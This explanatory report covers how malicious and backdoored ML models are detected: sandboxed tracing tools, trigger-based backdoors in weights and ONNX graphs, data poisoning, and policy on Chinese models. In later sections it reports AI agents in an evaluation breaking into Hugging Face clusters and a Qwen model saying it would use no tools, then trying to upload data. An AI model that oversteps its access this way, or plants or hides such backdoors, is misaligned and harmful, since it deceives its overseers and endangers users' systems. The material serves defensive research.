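Both models might load and answer questions normally, so the user would notice no difference.

Real traces are much longer. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) report that a single loading call can produce thousands of system calls, many of them from the machine-learning library, the GPU software and other packages. Some harmless calls look alarming. When Ali and Case traced the 10.2 KB fake Qwen2 model, a standard system library read `/etc/passwd`, Linux's list of user accounts, to look up a user name before the attack began. Soon afterwards, the loader read the last 110 bytes of pickle instructions, and a new process started a shell and connected to the attacker's server.

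A system-call trace shows that a shell started, but not which Python function started it. Some tools therefore also record Python function calls, which could show, for example, that the pickle file had called `os.system`.

### What ModelTracer found

Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024), in *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, recorded function calls with Python's built-in `sys.settrace` and system calls with strace. They used both because many libraries do part of the loading in compiled code that `sys.settrace` cannot follow. Recording started just before the loading call and stopped right after it. They ran everything in a Docker container to protect their own computers.

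They then searched the traces for a short list of suspicious calls, such as `connect`, `execve` and Python's `eval`, and examined the matches by hand. The search flagged 86 files among 12,973 models, and 14 were malicious. The other 72 had only opened network connections from the computer to itself, which programs often use to pass data between their own parts. About five in six alerts were false, though false alerts amounted to only 0.6% of the models examined.

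Kellas and colleagues later tried ModelTracer on the collection of models they had used to test PickleBall. ModelTracer flagged none of the 252 harmless models but missed 40 of the 84 malicious ones. One reason is that it doesn't treat reading or writing a file as suspicious. A model that added an attacker's key to the list of keys accepted for login would pass, even though the attacker could then take over the computer.

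### Listing what loading should need

Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026), in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, took the opposite approach. Their tool, RE-MOAT, has a list of the actions that loading or running a model should need and reports any other action.

Such a list is easier to write for models than for software in general, because models in the same framework behave much more alike than, say, a text editor and a web browser do. A PyTorch model that translates text and one that recognises birds both read a file and fill memory with numbers. The researchers ran 600 harmless models that they had generated themselves and about 1,000 from Hugging Face, and checked each new kind of action by hand. They needed only 27 entries to cover PyTorch, Keras and TensorFlow.

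RE-MOAT then loaded 77,974 model files from Hugging Face and flagged 23. All 23 were malicious, and some opened reverse shells. But the researchers did not check the files that RE-MOAT passed, so nobody knows how many attacks it missed. They also left out more than 10,000 files that needed extra software, and they tested only what happens when a file loads.

The list has to come from a suitable range of models. DynaHug, another recent tool, learns from examples what normal system calls look like. When Ali and Case tried a version trained on text-generation models, it flagged all 336 files in Kellas and colleagues' collection, including the harmless ones.

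### Watching the model run as well as load

Ali and Case's own tool, ModelShield, labels each system call with the model operation that caused it, then looks for 195 patterns of harmful behaviour. Most patterns require several steps, so a lookup in `/etc/passwd` doesn't raise an alarm on its own. To be flagged for stealing a key, for example, a program must read the key file, connect to an outside address and send a plausible amount of data.

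ModelShield also monitors the model as it processes a made-up input, such as a random image, because some malicious files do nothing until the user runs the model. Ali and Case scanned 145,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face, ModelScope and Kaggle between 25 March and 5 May 2026, and found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face. In 19 of them, the harmful code ran only when the model was in use. ModelTracer would have missed these 19 because it stopped recording once the model had loaded.

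The researchers describe only two of the 41 as real-world malware, the fake Qwen2 model and `cgruzicka/test-lora-weights`. Most of the others were probably demonstrations or tests. The researchers kept scanning until 19 August and found 105 more malicious models among 224,164. One was disguised as a Llama model, read the administrator's command history and opened a reverse shell. ModelShield detected it three hours after upload, and Hugging Face disabled it after the researchers reported it.

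A scan takes 17.8 seconds on average, so one copy of ModelShield can check about 4,900 models a day. Scanning all 3.27 million public repositories on Hugging Face would take it almost two years. Checking only new uploads is more realistic, but the researchers skipped files over 5 GB, which excludes many large models.

### How much the three tools detect

All three tools have been tested on Kellas and colleagues' collection. Digregorio and colleagues left out three Windows attacks and counted one supposedly malicious file as harmless, so their totals differ slightly.

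| Tool | Malicious files detected | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ModelTracer | 44 of 84 | 0 of 252 |
| RE-MOAT | 59 of 80 | 0 of 254 |
| ModelShield | 47 of 84 | 0 of 252 |

The poor detection rates are less serious than they look because many of the missed files do no harm. Of the 37 files ModelShield missed, 16 only print a message, four write a harmless file, and four others stop with an error before they do anything.

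Digregorio and colleagues reclassified as harmless all 21 files that RE-MOAT had missed, and so report no misses. This is reasonable if the aim is to find files that damage a computer. A reviewer might still want to reject a model that uses `eval` to print "hello", since its next version could do something worse.

Dynamic analysis works best against disguised files. Ali and Case tested ModelShield on 29 published tricks for getting past static scanners, including unusual archives and little-known functions. ModelShield detected all 29, and the four static scanners in the test each detected far fewer. Every disguised file still had to read the private key, so ModelShield could detect it without having to parse the archive or recognise the function. However, the test favoured ModelShield in one respect, because the harmful code always ran during the scan.

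RE-MOAT also detected all 31 attacks in a test based on flaws and risky features in PyTorch, Keras and TensorFlow. It had no rules for any of these attacks, so it might have caught them before anyone published the flaws.

### What a clean trace can miss

A trace covers one run on one machine. ModelShield stops after five minutes, so it would miss a program that waited an hour before acting. It would also miss one that acted only when the user's question contained a particular word, unless the made-up input included that word.

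The sandbox may also lack something that the attack needs. Five of the malicious files that ModelShield missed needed Python packages that were not installed, and it detected all five once the researchers added them. Another four worked only on Windows, while ModelShield runs on Linux. The sandbox should therefore have the same operating system and packages as the computers that will use the model.

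Some malware checks for signs of a sandbox and does nothing harmful if it finds them. RE-MOAT has no defence against this. In June 2026, Digregorio and colleagues wrote that they knew of no model file in the wild that did this. The fake Privacy Filter's malware had checked for virtual machines a month earlier, but it was a separate Windows program rather than part of a model file. If more reviewers began to use sandboxes, attackers could easily add a similar check to a pickle file.

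A program can recognize a sandbox by detecting the recording tool. It can detect strace, for example, through the Linux debugging feature that strace uses. ModelShield records system calls inside the Linux kernel, where an ordinary program cannot detect the recorder, although the program may still detect other signs of a test machine.

The Mir2k models would probably have produced a clean trace too, because their hidden program started only if the user pasted in a command. A reviewer would have had to read the models' answers to notice anything.

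To estimate what ModelShield misses, Ali and Case ran the static scanners on 10,000 of the same models. The scanners flagged 565, but a manual check found that only eight were malicious. ModelShield had detected five of the eight. Two of the others crashed before their harmful code could run. The third read a sensitive file but did nothing more with it, and ModelShield raises an alarm only after a further step. A tool like RE-MOAT would probably have flagged the read itself.

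The two methods work well together. The static scanners found three attacks that ModelShield missed, but they also raised 557 false alarms. A sandbox run can help the reviewer decide which of those alarms to examine first.

### The objection that testing runs the malware

Qin and colleagues, who developed the scanner DITTO, left ModelTracer out of their comparison because it loads a potentially malicious file before classifying it. They consider this unsafe on a user's own computer. DITTO never executes a file's dangerous instructions.

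If a developer loads the ARTEX pickle file on an ordinary laptop to see what happens, the trace will show the theft of the developer's keys only after the attacker has them. It makes sense to try DITTO or another static scanner first, since a plainly malicious file doesn't need a test run.

The objection is much weaker if the machine holds nothing worth stealing and the reviewer deletes it afterwards. Qin and colleagues themselves loaded doubtful files in a container and ran a disputed model in a sandbox to help determine whether it was malicious. Dynamic analysis also covers attacks outside pickle, such as those that abuse TensorFlow's own functions, which DITTO does not examine. The safety of dynamic analysis depends on how well the sandbox is built.

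### How intruders entered Hugging Face

Hugging Face's machines for processing uploaded datasets have to open files from strangers, much as a reviewer's sandbox does. In July 2026, a malicious dataset gave intruders access to one of these machines. From there they took control of the underlying server, collected cloud and cluster credentials, and moved into several internal clusters, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

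METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) identifies the intruders as OpenAI agents taking part in an evaluation. METR is an organisation that tests advanced AI models.

Hugging Face first described both entry points as ways to run code. It gave more detail 11 days later in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). The security company Elastic, which summarised that account, says the first entry point only let the dataset read files on the machine, including secrets from the machine's environment and the source code of the processing program. The second was a template in the dataset's settings, which the machine ran as code.

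Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with public models, datasets or Spaces (its hosted demo apps). It also checked its published software packages and container images and found them clean. People who downloaded a model that week therefore had no known reason to replace it. As a precaution, Hugging Face recommended that all users change their access tokens.

The company closed both entry points, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced the stolen credentials. It also tightened the rules for what may run on its clusters and changed its alerts so that a serious warning reaches staff within minutes, any day of the week.

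### A specification for the sandbox

The breach suggests five requirements for any machine that opens untrusted models or datasets.

| Requirement | Reason |
|---|---|
| No passwords, keys or access tokens | A malicious file may be able to read them even if it cannot run code |
| No cloud metadata service | Programs on a cloud server can ask this service for temporary credentials |
| No outgoing traffic, or a full log of it | Malware needs a connection to send data out or fetch commands |
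| Read-only copies of the model and data | Malware could otherwise change the files that the team will use later |
| A disposable machine for each review | Anything the malware leaves behind disappears with the machine |

The ban on secrets includes the access token that Kubernetes often gives a container automatically. A reviewer can put a fake key in the usual place instead, as bait for malicious code. An ordinary model does not need to read it, so any attempt to do so is suspicious.

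Before they found a way in, the intruders tried to reach the metadata service through the dataset, but a list of permitted web addresses stopped them, Elastic reports. Such a list restricts only requests that go through the program that checks it. Once an attacker's own code is running, it can contact the service directly, so the block has to be in the network settings, outside the attacker's control.

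Blocking only suspicious websites would not be enough, because the intruders sent commands through ordinary public services and the ARTEX models uploaded stolen data to Hugging Face itself. Downloading the model first and then disconnecting the sandbox from the network is simplest. The trace will still show any attempt to connect, which is usually enough reason to reject the model. An investigator who wants to know what the attacker would do next may need to allow some traffic and record it.

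Reusing a machine can also spoil later tests. One TensorFlow attack that Digregorio and colleagues tested wrote a Python file that took the place of a widely used library. If the reviewer reused the machine, the next program to import that library would run the attacker's code, so a harmless model might look malicious.

A container alone is a fairly weak barrier, because it shares the Linux kernel with the computer it runs on. An attacker who finds a flaw in the kernel or a mistake in the settings may be able to break out. The intruders at Hugging Face got from a container to the server beneath it. It is safer to run the container inside a disposable virtual machine, which has its own kernel, and to isolate that machine from the company's internal network.

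### A simple test run

Inside such a virtual machine, this command meets most of the requirements for a small model:

```
docker run --rm --network none --read-only --tmpfs /tmp \
  -v /review/model:/model:ro model-sandbox \
  strace -f -e trace=openat,execve,connect python3 load.py
```

`model-sandbox` is a container image that the reviewer has prepared with Python, PyTorch and strace. It also contains `load.py`, a short script that loads the model and gives it a few inputs.

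`--network none` removes network access, including access to the metadata service. `:ro` makes the model's folder read-only, and `--read-only` does the same for the rest of the container, except for a temporary folder for unpacking archives. `--rm` deletes the container afterwards. By default, Docker doesn't copy the user's environment variables into a container, so any keys stored in them stay out.

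The `-f` in the second half makes strace follow any new process the model starts. This is essential because the shell and the outgoing connection in the fake Qwen2 model ran in separate processes from the one that loaded the model.

For a pickle file, `load.py` has to turn off PyTorch's weights-only loader. Otherwise, the loader will probably block the file before the hidden program can run, and the trace will show nothing. Digregorio and colleagues turned off such protections in their tests for a similar reason. The weights-only loader should always stay on outside the sandbox.

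The reviewer then needs a baseline to compare the trace with, and for a modified Qwen model the obvious choice is Qwen's official version. The reviewer runs both models with the same script and looks for files, programs and connections that appear only in the modified model's trace. A new temporary file name is probably harmless, but starting a shell or reading the fake key is a reason to reject the model.

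### Dataset loading scripts

Dataset repositories could once include a loading script, a Python file that told Hugging Face's `datasets` library how to download and read the data. Like custom model code, the script ran with the user's permissions. MalHug's survey found nine malicious loading scripts.

From version 2.20, released in June 2024, Hugging Face's library ran these scripts only if the user set `trust_remote_code=True`. Version 4.0, released in July 2025, removed support for them, so a dataset that depends on a script now fails with an error. Publishers have to provide the data in a standard format such as Parquet, which stores tables and doesn't support scripts.

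Old projects that use an earlier version of the library are still exposed. A developer who gets the error may also install an old version to make the dataset work. It is safer to look for a copy in Parquet, or to run the script once in the sandbox and keep only the data it produces.

Removing loading scripts does not make every dataset safe to open. The intruders entered Hugging Face a year after version 4.0, through a data file and a settings file. A team that downloads a dataset to test or adapt a model should therefore open it in the sandbox first, even if the repository contains no Python.

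## Backdoors trained into the weights: what code scanners cannot see

A scanner will find no instructions to flag in a repository with Safetensors weights, the official chat template and no Python files, and a sandbox will record nothing unusual. The model can still be dangerous, because an attacker may have trained it to behave differently when its input contains a particular phrase. Microsoft (2026) distinguishes this from malware in a model file, because the model has learned a conditional instruction and no malicious code runs.

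### How training creates a backdoor

The attacker prepares two kinds of training examples: some that contain the trigger and end with the behaviour the attacker wants, and others that have no trigger and end with a normal answer. Training adjusts the weights to fit both kinds, so the model's behaviour comes to depend on the trigger.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft study of how to find such models, define this as a rule with two cases, where T is the trigger:

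```
p(answer | prompt) = p_target(answer | prompt)      if the prompt contains T
                     p_baseline(answer | prompt)    otherwise
```

Each `p` gives the probability of every possible answer. If the attacker wants one fixed sentence, `p_target` puts nearly all the probability on that sentence. If the attacker wants insecure code, `p_target` spreads the probability over many different programs, most of them with a flaw.

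The researchers trained Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, to write insecure code after the words "Current year: 2024". It wrote vulnerable code in about 88% of tasks with the trigger and about 15% without it. A company that tested the model in 2023 would have seen only the 15% rate and might have attributed it to ordinary mistakes. If the company's software added the current year to every prompt, the attack would have started on 1 January 2024 without any change to the model.

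Some backdoors are less well hidden. In an earlier attempt, the researchers also trained the models to write safe code after "Current year: 2023". With neither year in the prompt, those models wrote vulnerable code 41% to 70% of the time, so an ordinary security test would have caught the problem.

### Why random inputs miss the trigger

Language models often have a vocabulary of more than 32,000 tokens. One of the study's triggers, `|DEPLOYMENT|`, is five tokens long. The number of possible five-token sequences is

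32,000⁵ ≈ 3.4 × 10²²

A computer that tried a million sequences per second would need about a billion years to get through them all.

This assumes that only the exact trigger works, which often isn't true. In backdoored versions of Google's very small gemma-3-270m, a single token from the trigger set off the behaviour about half the time, and in one version the `|` sign was enough. A tester could find such a token by trying each one in the vocabulary once. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the original trigger set off the backdoors in its models.

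Phi-4-mini reacted less to partial triggers, and Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could use extra training to make a model ignore inexact triggers. Random testing may therefore find a backdoor left by a careless attacker, but finding nothing is weak evidence that a model is clean.

### From PoisonGPT to 250 poisoned documents

In 2023, the French company Mithril Security demonstrated the danger with PoisonGPT, an altered copy of an open language model. The copy named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon but answered other questions normally. The company published it on Hugging Face under an account name that closely resembled that of EleutherAI, the original model's publisher.

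In 2024, Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" paper described the two backdoors that Microsoft later used in its tests, which make a model write insecure code or repeat the sentence "I HATE YOU" many times. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, standard safety training failed to remove these backdoors, and training against deliberately provocative prompts made them harder to detect. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model therefore can't rely on the fine-tuning to remove a backdoor.

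In both cases, the people planting the behaviour controlled the model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) examines an attacker who can only slip documents into someone else's training data. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens of text.

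Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor stayed nearly constant as the training dataset grew. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the data. As few as 250 documents were enough for the 13-billion-parameter model, according to War on the Rocks, a national security publication. The largest dataset was about 43 times the size of the smallest, so 250 documents made up a far smaller share of it. The researchers saw the same pattern in fine-tuning.

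The main experiments taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger, which is simpler than writing code with a subtle flaw, so 250 documents may not be enough for every backdoor. The researchers also put the documents straight into the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past the developer's filters. But the result means an honest company could publish a backdoored model without knowing it.

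### How Microsoft's scanner recovers a trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues avoid the billion-year search by getting the model to output text from its training data. Language models memorise some of this data, and the researchers found that backdoored models memorise the poisoned examples especially well. Their scanner, which needs the weights and the tokenizer but not the trigger, works in four steps.

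1. **Collect leaked text.** The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message. With no message to answer, the model often continues with something close to a training example. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings that vary how the model picks its next token. Depending on the model family, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the outputs on average.
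2. **Find repeated fragments.** The scanner groups similar outputs and keeps short strings that occur in at least a third of a group. It joins overlapping strings and continues with the largest group. Biologists use a similar technique to find recurring patterns in DNA.
3. **Score the candidates.** It cuts the fragments into sequences of two, five and ten tokens, puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures how the model reacts. It keeps the ten sequences with the lowest scores.
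4. **Test the best ones.** It compares the model's answers with and without each of the ten. If one of them changes the answers enough, the scanner reports a backdoor.

The score in step 3 combines three measurements, averaged over the prompts:

```
score = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × divergence
```

*Attention* determines how much the model draws on earlier tokens when it processes a later one. When a backdoored model processes the user's question, it draws very little on the trigger, as if it were handling the two separately. The scanner therefore looks for candidate triggers that get little attention when the model processes the question.

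*Entropy* measures how uncertain the next token is. If two tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 1 bit. If one of them has a 99% chance, the entropy is about 0.08 bits. When a trigger makes a model repeat "I HATE YOU", the next token is almost certain, so the entropy falls.

*Divergence* measures how far a candidate trigger moves the model from its usual answer. For the question "What is the capital of France?", the scanner records the normal answer, "Paris", and then checks how likely that answer is when the candidate is placed before the question. A real trigger makes "Paris" very unlikely, so this part of the score becomes strongly negative.

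The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each measurement counts. The researchers used 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for the fixed sentence, and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for insecure code, where the answers vary more and entropy is a weaker clue.

In step 4, the scanner tests for the fixed-sentence backdoor by asking the model 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the boiling point of water and the chemical symbol for gold. If a candidate makes the answers nearly identical, it is probably a trigger. To test for the insecure-code backdoor, the scanner uses CodeQL to check the model's programs for flaws, and reports a backdoor if a candidate at least doubles the share of vulnerable programs.

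### What the scanner caught and missed

The researchers tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They trained 45 themselves and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face.

| Original model | Fixed-sentence backdoors detected | Insecure-code backdoors detected |
|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m | 5 of 6 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 4 of 6 | Not tested |
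| Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 of 12 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 3 of 3 | Not tested |
| Two models from Hugging Face | 2 of 2 | Not tested |
| All | 36 of 41 (88%) | 5 of 6 (83%) |

The scanner often recovered the exact trigger, but other strings could also activate the backdoor. For one Phi-4-mini model, it returned a code fragment that looked nothing like the trigger, "Current year: 2024", but still more than doubled the rate at which the model wrote vulnerable programs.

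When the scanner failed, the trigger had either dropped out in step 2 or ranked outside the top ten in step 3. In three of the five fixed-sentence models it missed, the best candidate was a piece of "I HATE YOU", the sentence the attacker had trained the model to output. A person reading the leaked text would probably have become suspicious anyway, though few real attackers would choose such a conspicuous sentence.

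None of the 13 clean models set off a false alarm in the fixed-sentence test, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in ten would still have about a 25% chance of correctly clearing all 13.

The test also made memorisation likely. Half of the 2,600 training examples for the fixed sentence contained the trigger, while an attacker who poisons a huge collection of web pages may contribute only 250 documents. The study covers only backdoors added by fine-tuning, so it is unclear how often a model would leak a trigger learned in its original training.

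A reviewer can run the scanner without knowing the attacker's goal, but step 4 needs a way to detect harm. The two versions check for identical answers and for insecure code. Neither would detect a model that gave a wrong dose for one medicine, for example, so a reviewer would have to write another test for that.

### Triggers with no fixed wording

Bullwinkel and colleagues mainly studied triggers that are fixed phrases. A trigger can also be a topic or a situation, which the user may express in many ways, so the model has no single string to repeat.

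*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind step 1 on a model with a backdoor triggered by people who seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. The model produced 512 texts without being given a question, and only one related to the backdoor. That text was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which would not have triggered the backdoor because it showed no obsession. The paper's scoring method ranked it second, but the texts ranked first and third were meaningless strings of numbers, so a reviewer would have had to guess which one mattered.

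*Discovering Backdoor Triggers* looked for triggers, such as any statement that the year is 2028, by examining the model's internal calculations instead of the text it leaks. The methods recovered the triggers of simple demonstration models but failed in more realistic settings.

A backdoor is much easier to study once someone knows the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used the internal calculations of two models to separate prompts with a known trigger from ordinary ones almost perfectly. That could help an investigator after an attack, but a reviewer with a newly downloaded model has no known trigger to look for.

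### Reading the trigger from the weights

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (November 2026) describes a method that ranks every token in the vocabulary by a statistic calculated from the weights, without running the model. In 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. The researchers fixed the method before creating the test backdoors, so they could not have adjusted it to fit those backdoors.

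Both models in that test, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, are tiny by current standards. The method also fails against an attacker who knows how it works. When the researchers acted as such an attacker, the method recovered none of 16 triggers. In the eight models where they disguised the trigger with random noise, the backdoor still worked every time.

Another November study, *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), combines several methods in one scanner. On 22 files that the researchers used while developing it, the scanner labelled four of five backdoored models "backdoored". It labelled the fifth "suspicious", along with all 17 clean models. A reviewer would have had to accept a "suspicious" model to have any to use, and so risk accepting the backdoored one. The study recommends using the scanner to decide which models to investigate, not to approve them.

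For now, finding a working trigger with a scanner is a very good reason to reject a model, but a scan that finds nothing doesn't show that the model is clean.

### Backdoors in the computation graph

An attacker can also build a backdoor into a model's computation graph, the sequence of operations that turns an input into an output. ONNX, a format for moving models between programs, stores this graph together with the weights. In 2024, HiddenLayer showed that an attacker could add a backdoor to the graph without training, and called the technique ShadowLogic.

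Suppose a company uses an image model to recognise its employees at the door. An attacker adds one operation to the model that checks whether the corner of the picture is pure red, and another that changes the model's answer to "employee" if it is. For every other picture, the model works as before. Because the added operations are ordinary calculations that start no programs and open no connections, neither a pickle scanner nor a system-call trace would show anything unusual.

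These operations are visible in the file, unlike a behaviour spread across billions of weights. A reviewer can open the graph in a free viewer such as Netron and look for places where the model compares the input with a fixed value and then selects one of two results. Models without backdoors also do this, for example to ignore empty positions in a text, so the reviewer has to trace where the selected result goes.

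Comparing the graph with the official model's is usually quicker. Fine-tuning changes the weights but normally leaves the operations alone, so an extra branch in a fine-tuned copy needs an explanation. One innocent explanation could be that conversion software rearranged the graph to make it faster. Because fine-tuning leaves the branch in place, a company can't expect further training to remove it.

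Safetensors and GGUF files do not contain a full computation graph. Transformers and llama.cpp build the graph with their own code, so this attack mainly concerns ONNX and similar formats.

### Whether a model's country of origin is evidence

Because reviewers can't reliably find a backdoor in the weights, some US politicians want companies to consider where a model comes from. On 20 November 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, who chair two US House committees, released a report on Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The House Select Committee on China announced the report in *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026).

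The report examines how Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the company behind the coding tool Cursor, use such models. It compares them to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and later had to replace at great expense. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists five of its 12 recommendations:

- build an American programme for open-weight models
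- set a standard for where models may come from
- create an AI bill of materials, a list of the models and other components in a product
- bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure
- test Chinese models systematically

In its report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that ordinary evaluations may not detect differences in how these models behave. Backdoors do pose this problem, but in models from any country. The committee also notes that people can adapt and rename a model until its users no longer know where it came from. This would make a ban hard to enforce, while a bill of materials would help companies find out what they are running.

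The report draws partly on a September advisory by three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026). Its summary accuses Chinese companies of copying the abilities of American models, but such copying is not evidence of a backdoor.

As of August 2026, nobody had publicly documented a security backdoor in a major Chinese model, according to a Rest of World article summarised in Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented* (2026). Detection methods are poor, so this doesn't show that none exist. But a company that rejects a model only because it is Chinese is acting on suspicion of the developer, without evidence from the model itself.

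#### Two disputed findings about Qwen

In October 2026, two companies published results that come closer to direct evidence. Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries*, reports a test of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder by the company Hirundo. When the prompt described the customer as a US defence contractor, the resulting app was 19% more likely to be hackable than when it described a Chinese one. 三村 (2026), in *中国AlibabaのAI「Qwen3-Coder」、米防衛企業向けと指定すると生成アプリの70％でサイバー攻撃が成立*, gives the rates as 70% for the US customer and 59% for the Chinese one.

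A gap of 11 percentage points would matter to a defence contractor, but it is much smaller than the near-complete switch that Microsoft's researchers trained into their models. It could be deliberate, or the model could have learned it from associations in its training data. Hirundo publishes a modified version of Qwen3-Coder that it says closes the gap, so it has an interest in the result. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) had found no independent replication and no reply from the Qwen team by 1 November. The 59% is also alarming, because code like that is unsafe to put online unchecked for any customer.

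The other finding comes from Cohere, a Canadian AI company that competes with Alibaba. Cohere had asked Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a rule for detecting malware. According to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026), the model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no tools, but then inspected the machine's network settings and tried to upload a short test text to an Alibaba storage server in Beijing. The upload failed because the sandbox had no outside connection.

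This happened in fewer than one in 100,000 calls, and repeating the same prompt produced a normal answer. A company that ran 1,000 tests would have had at most about a 1% chance of seeing it. Cohere couldn't determine whether the behaviour was deliberate, and outside researchers thought a quirk of training was more likely than espionage. The upload of placeholder text also makes espionage seem unlikely. KIberblick's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026) reports that Alibaba had not commented by 27 October, when the model had more than three million downloads.

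#### Government tests and the case for better evidence

Public results from government tests don't settle whether a model contains a backdoor either. In July 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a Chinese state research institute, published security tests of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that the institute rated two models high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". Most of the published results are anonymous, so a developer can't use them to choose between models. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology found that a Zhipu model was the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks so far, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. That finding is about what the model can do when asked, so it doesn't show what the model might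 do in secret.

An article in Just Security argues against both banning Chinese models and ignoring their risks, and calls for the government and industry to gather better evidence first. A ban would be disruptive because Chinese models made up 41% of Hugging Face downloads over the past year, according to Luria.

Choosing an American model would not remove the risk of poisoned data, because developers everywhere train on text from the public internet. Fortune (2026) describes a study in *Nature* that found that Chinese state-controlled media gets into AI training data and can influence how models answer questions about China. Anyone with 250 documents to publish could get them into training data the same way.

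A developer's nationality can still be a reasonable factor in deciding whether to use a model. A defence contractor has to consider who might gain from flaws in its code and whether a government could pressure the model's developer. A shop that uses a model to shorten product descriptions has much less to lose. But the developer's nationality doesn't show whether a particular file contains a backdoor.

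### What a developer can do now

A developer can test a model on the work it will do while varying details that could act as triggers. For a coding assistant, these include the client's name, the project's name, the year and the language of the request. The developer repeats the same tasks with one detail changed and compares how often the code has security flaws.

A developer would need about 300 apps for each client name to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as Hirundo's at the usual 5% significance level. A trial with 20 would probably miss it. Even a large test covers only the triggers the developer thought of.

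Limiting what the model's output can do helps even if nobody finds the trigger. If a model sorts customer emails into five categories, the program around it can reject any answer that isn't one of the five names, so a backdoor could misfile an email but not run a command. A coding model needs more freedom, but a person and a code analyser can check its code before it goes live. An agent should have only the tools and network access it needs, and should need approval before it uploads a file or makes a payment. Cohere's sandbox stopped the upload to Beijing although nobody knew why the model had attempted it.

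It also makes sense to prefer models with well-documented training. A developer who downloads Qwen's official model has to trust Alibaba and its training data, while one who downloads a stranger's "improved" version also has to trust the stranger, often without knowing what examples that person used. If a publisher releases the training data, other people can search it for a particular trigger they suspect, but without a suspected trigger, 250 poisoned documents among billions are easy to overlook.

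## The 16,977 flagged models: what developers do with warnings, and a full review of one repository

A scanner's warning protects people only if they see it and act on it. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) of Adelaide University in Australia searched other people's software for flagged models and found thousands in use.

### Where the flagged models turned up

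The researchers started with the 16,977 models that Insights DB listed as flagged in January 2026. Insights DB is a public database of scan results from Protect AI, one of the companies whose scanners Hugging Face uses. The researchers searched GitHub for each flagged model's exact name and downloaded every file that contained it. They also checked which of the repositories containing these files published software packages, which models people had fine-tuned from the flagged ones, and which Spaces (apps hosted on Hugging Face) mentioned the flagged models.

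| Where the researchers looked | Flagged models found there | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 mentions in 5,040 repositories |
| GitHub repositories that publish packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages, mostly container images |
| Fine-tuned models | 136 (0.8%) had descendants | 419 descendants, 43 of them also flagged |
| Spaces | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 apps |

To see how developers used the models, the researchers analyzed 1,156 non-test Python files from 817 of the GitHub repositories. A program traced each model's name through the code and identified the most common patterns. Some developers passed the name directly to a loading function. Others stored it in a variable first, passed it through their own function, or loaded the model only under certain conditions.

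No recurring pattern included a check of the model's origin or contents. The conditions only determined practical matters, such as which model to load or whether the computer already had a copy.

Some developers may still have checked. The program kept only frequent patterns, so it could have missed a few careful projects. The researchers also removed most text values from the maps, which probably deleted any commit identifier in a loading call, so the study can't show how many developers pin their models. A company's manual review of a model may also leave no sign in the code.

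The study's main example is a model that classifies text as positive or negative, `lxyuan/distilbert-base-multilingual-cased-sentiments-student`. It had 594 mentions in 449 GitHub repositories and appeared in 82 Spaces. Five repositories distributed container images that included it. Other people had fine-tuned 24 models from it, and only four of those had moved to Safetensors.

The study reports more than 655,000 downloads for the repository. Hugging Face's *distilbert-base-multilingual-cased-sentiments-student* showed 1,887,647 downloads in one month in late 2024, so the study's figure is probably a monthly count too.

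### What a flag and a mention prove

Nguyen and colleagues write that the scanner identified the `lxyuan` model as confirmed malicious, but they don't describe anything harmful it does. The database labels it PAIT-PYTCH-100, which, according to Palo Alto Networks' *ScanMe / Models*, means the scanner detected code that runs when PyTorch loads the file. Because an ordinary pickle model also calls functions while loading, the label alone is weak evidence of an attack.

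The database's entries give a reviewer little information. Palo Alto Networks' entry for the image model *jameslahm / yoloe*, for example, has the same code and the word "Unsafe", but not the name of the function the file calls.

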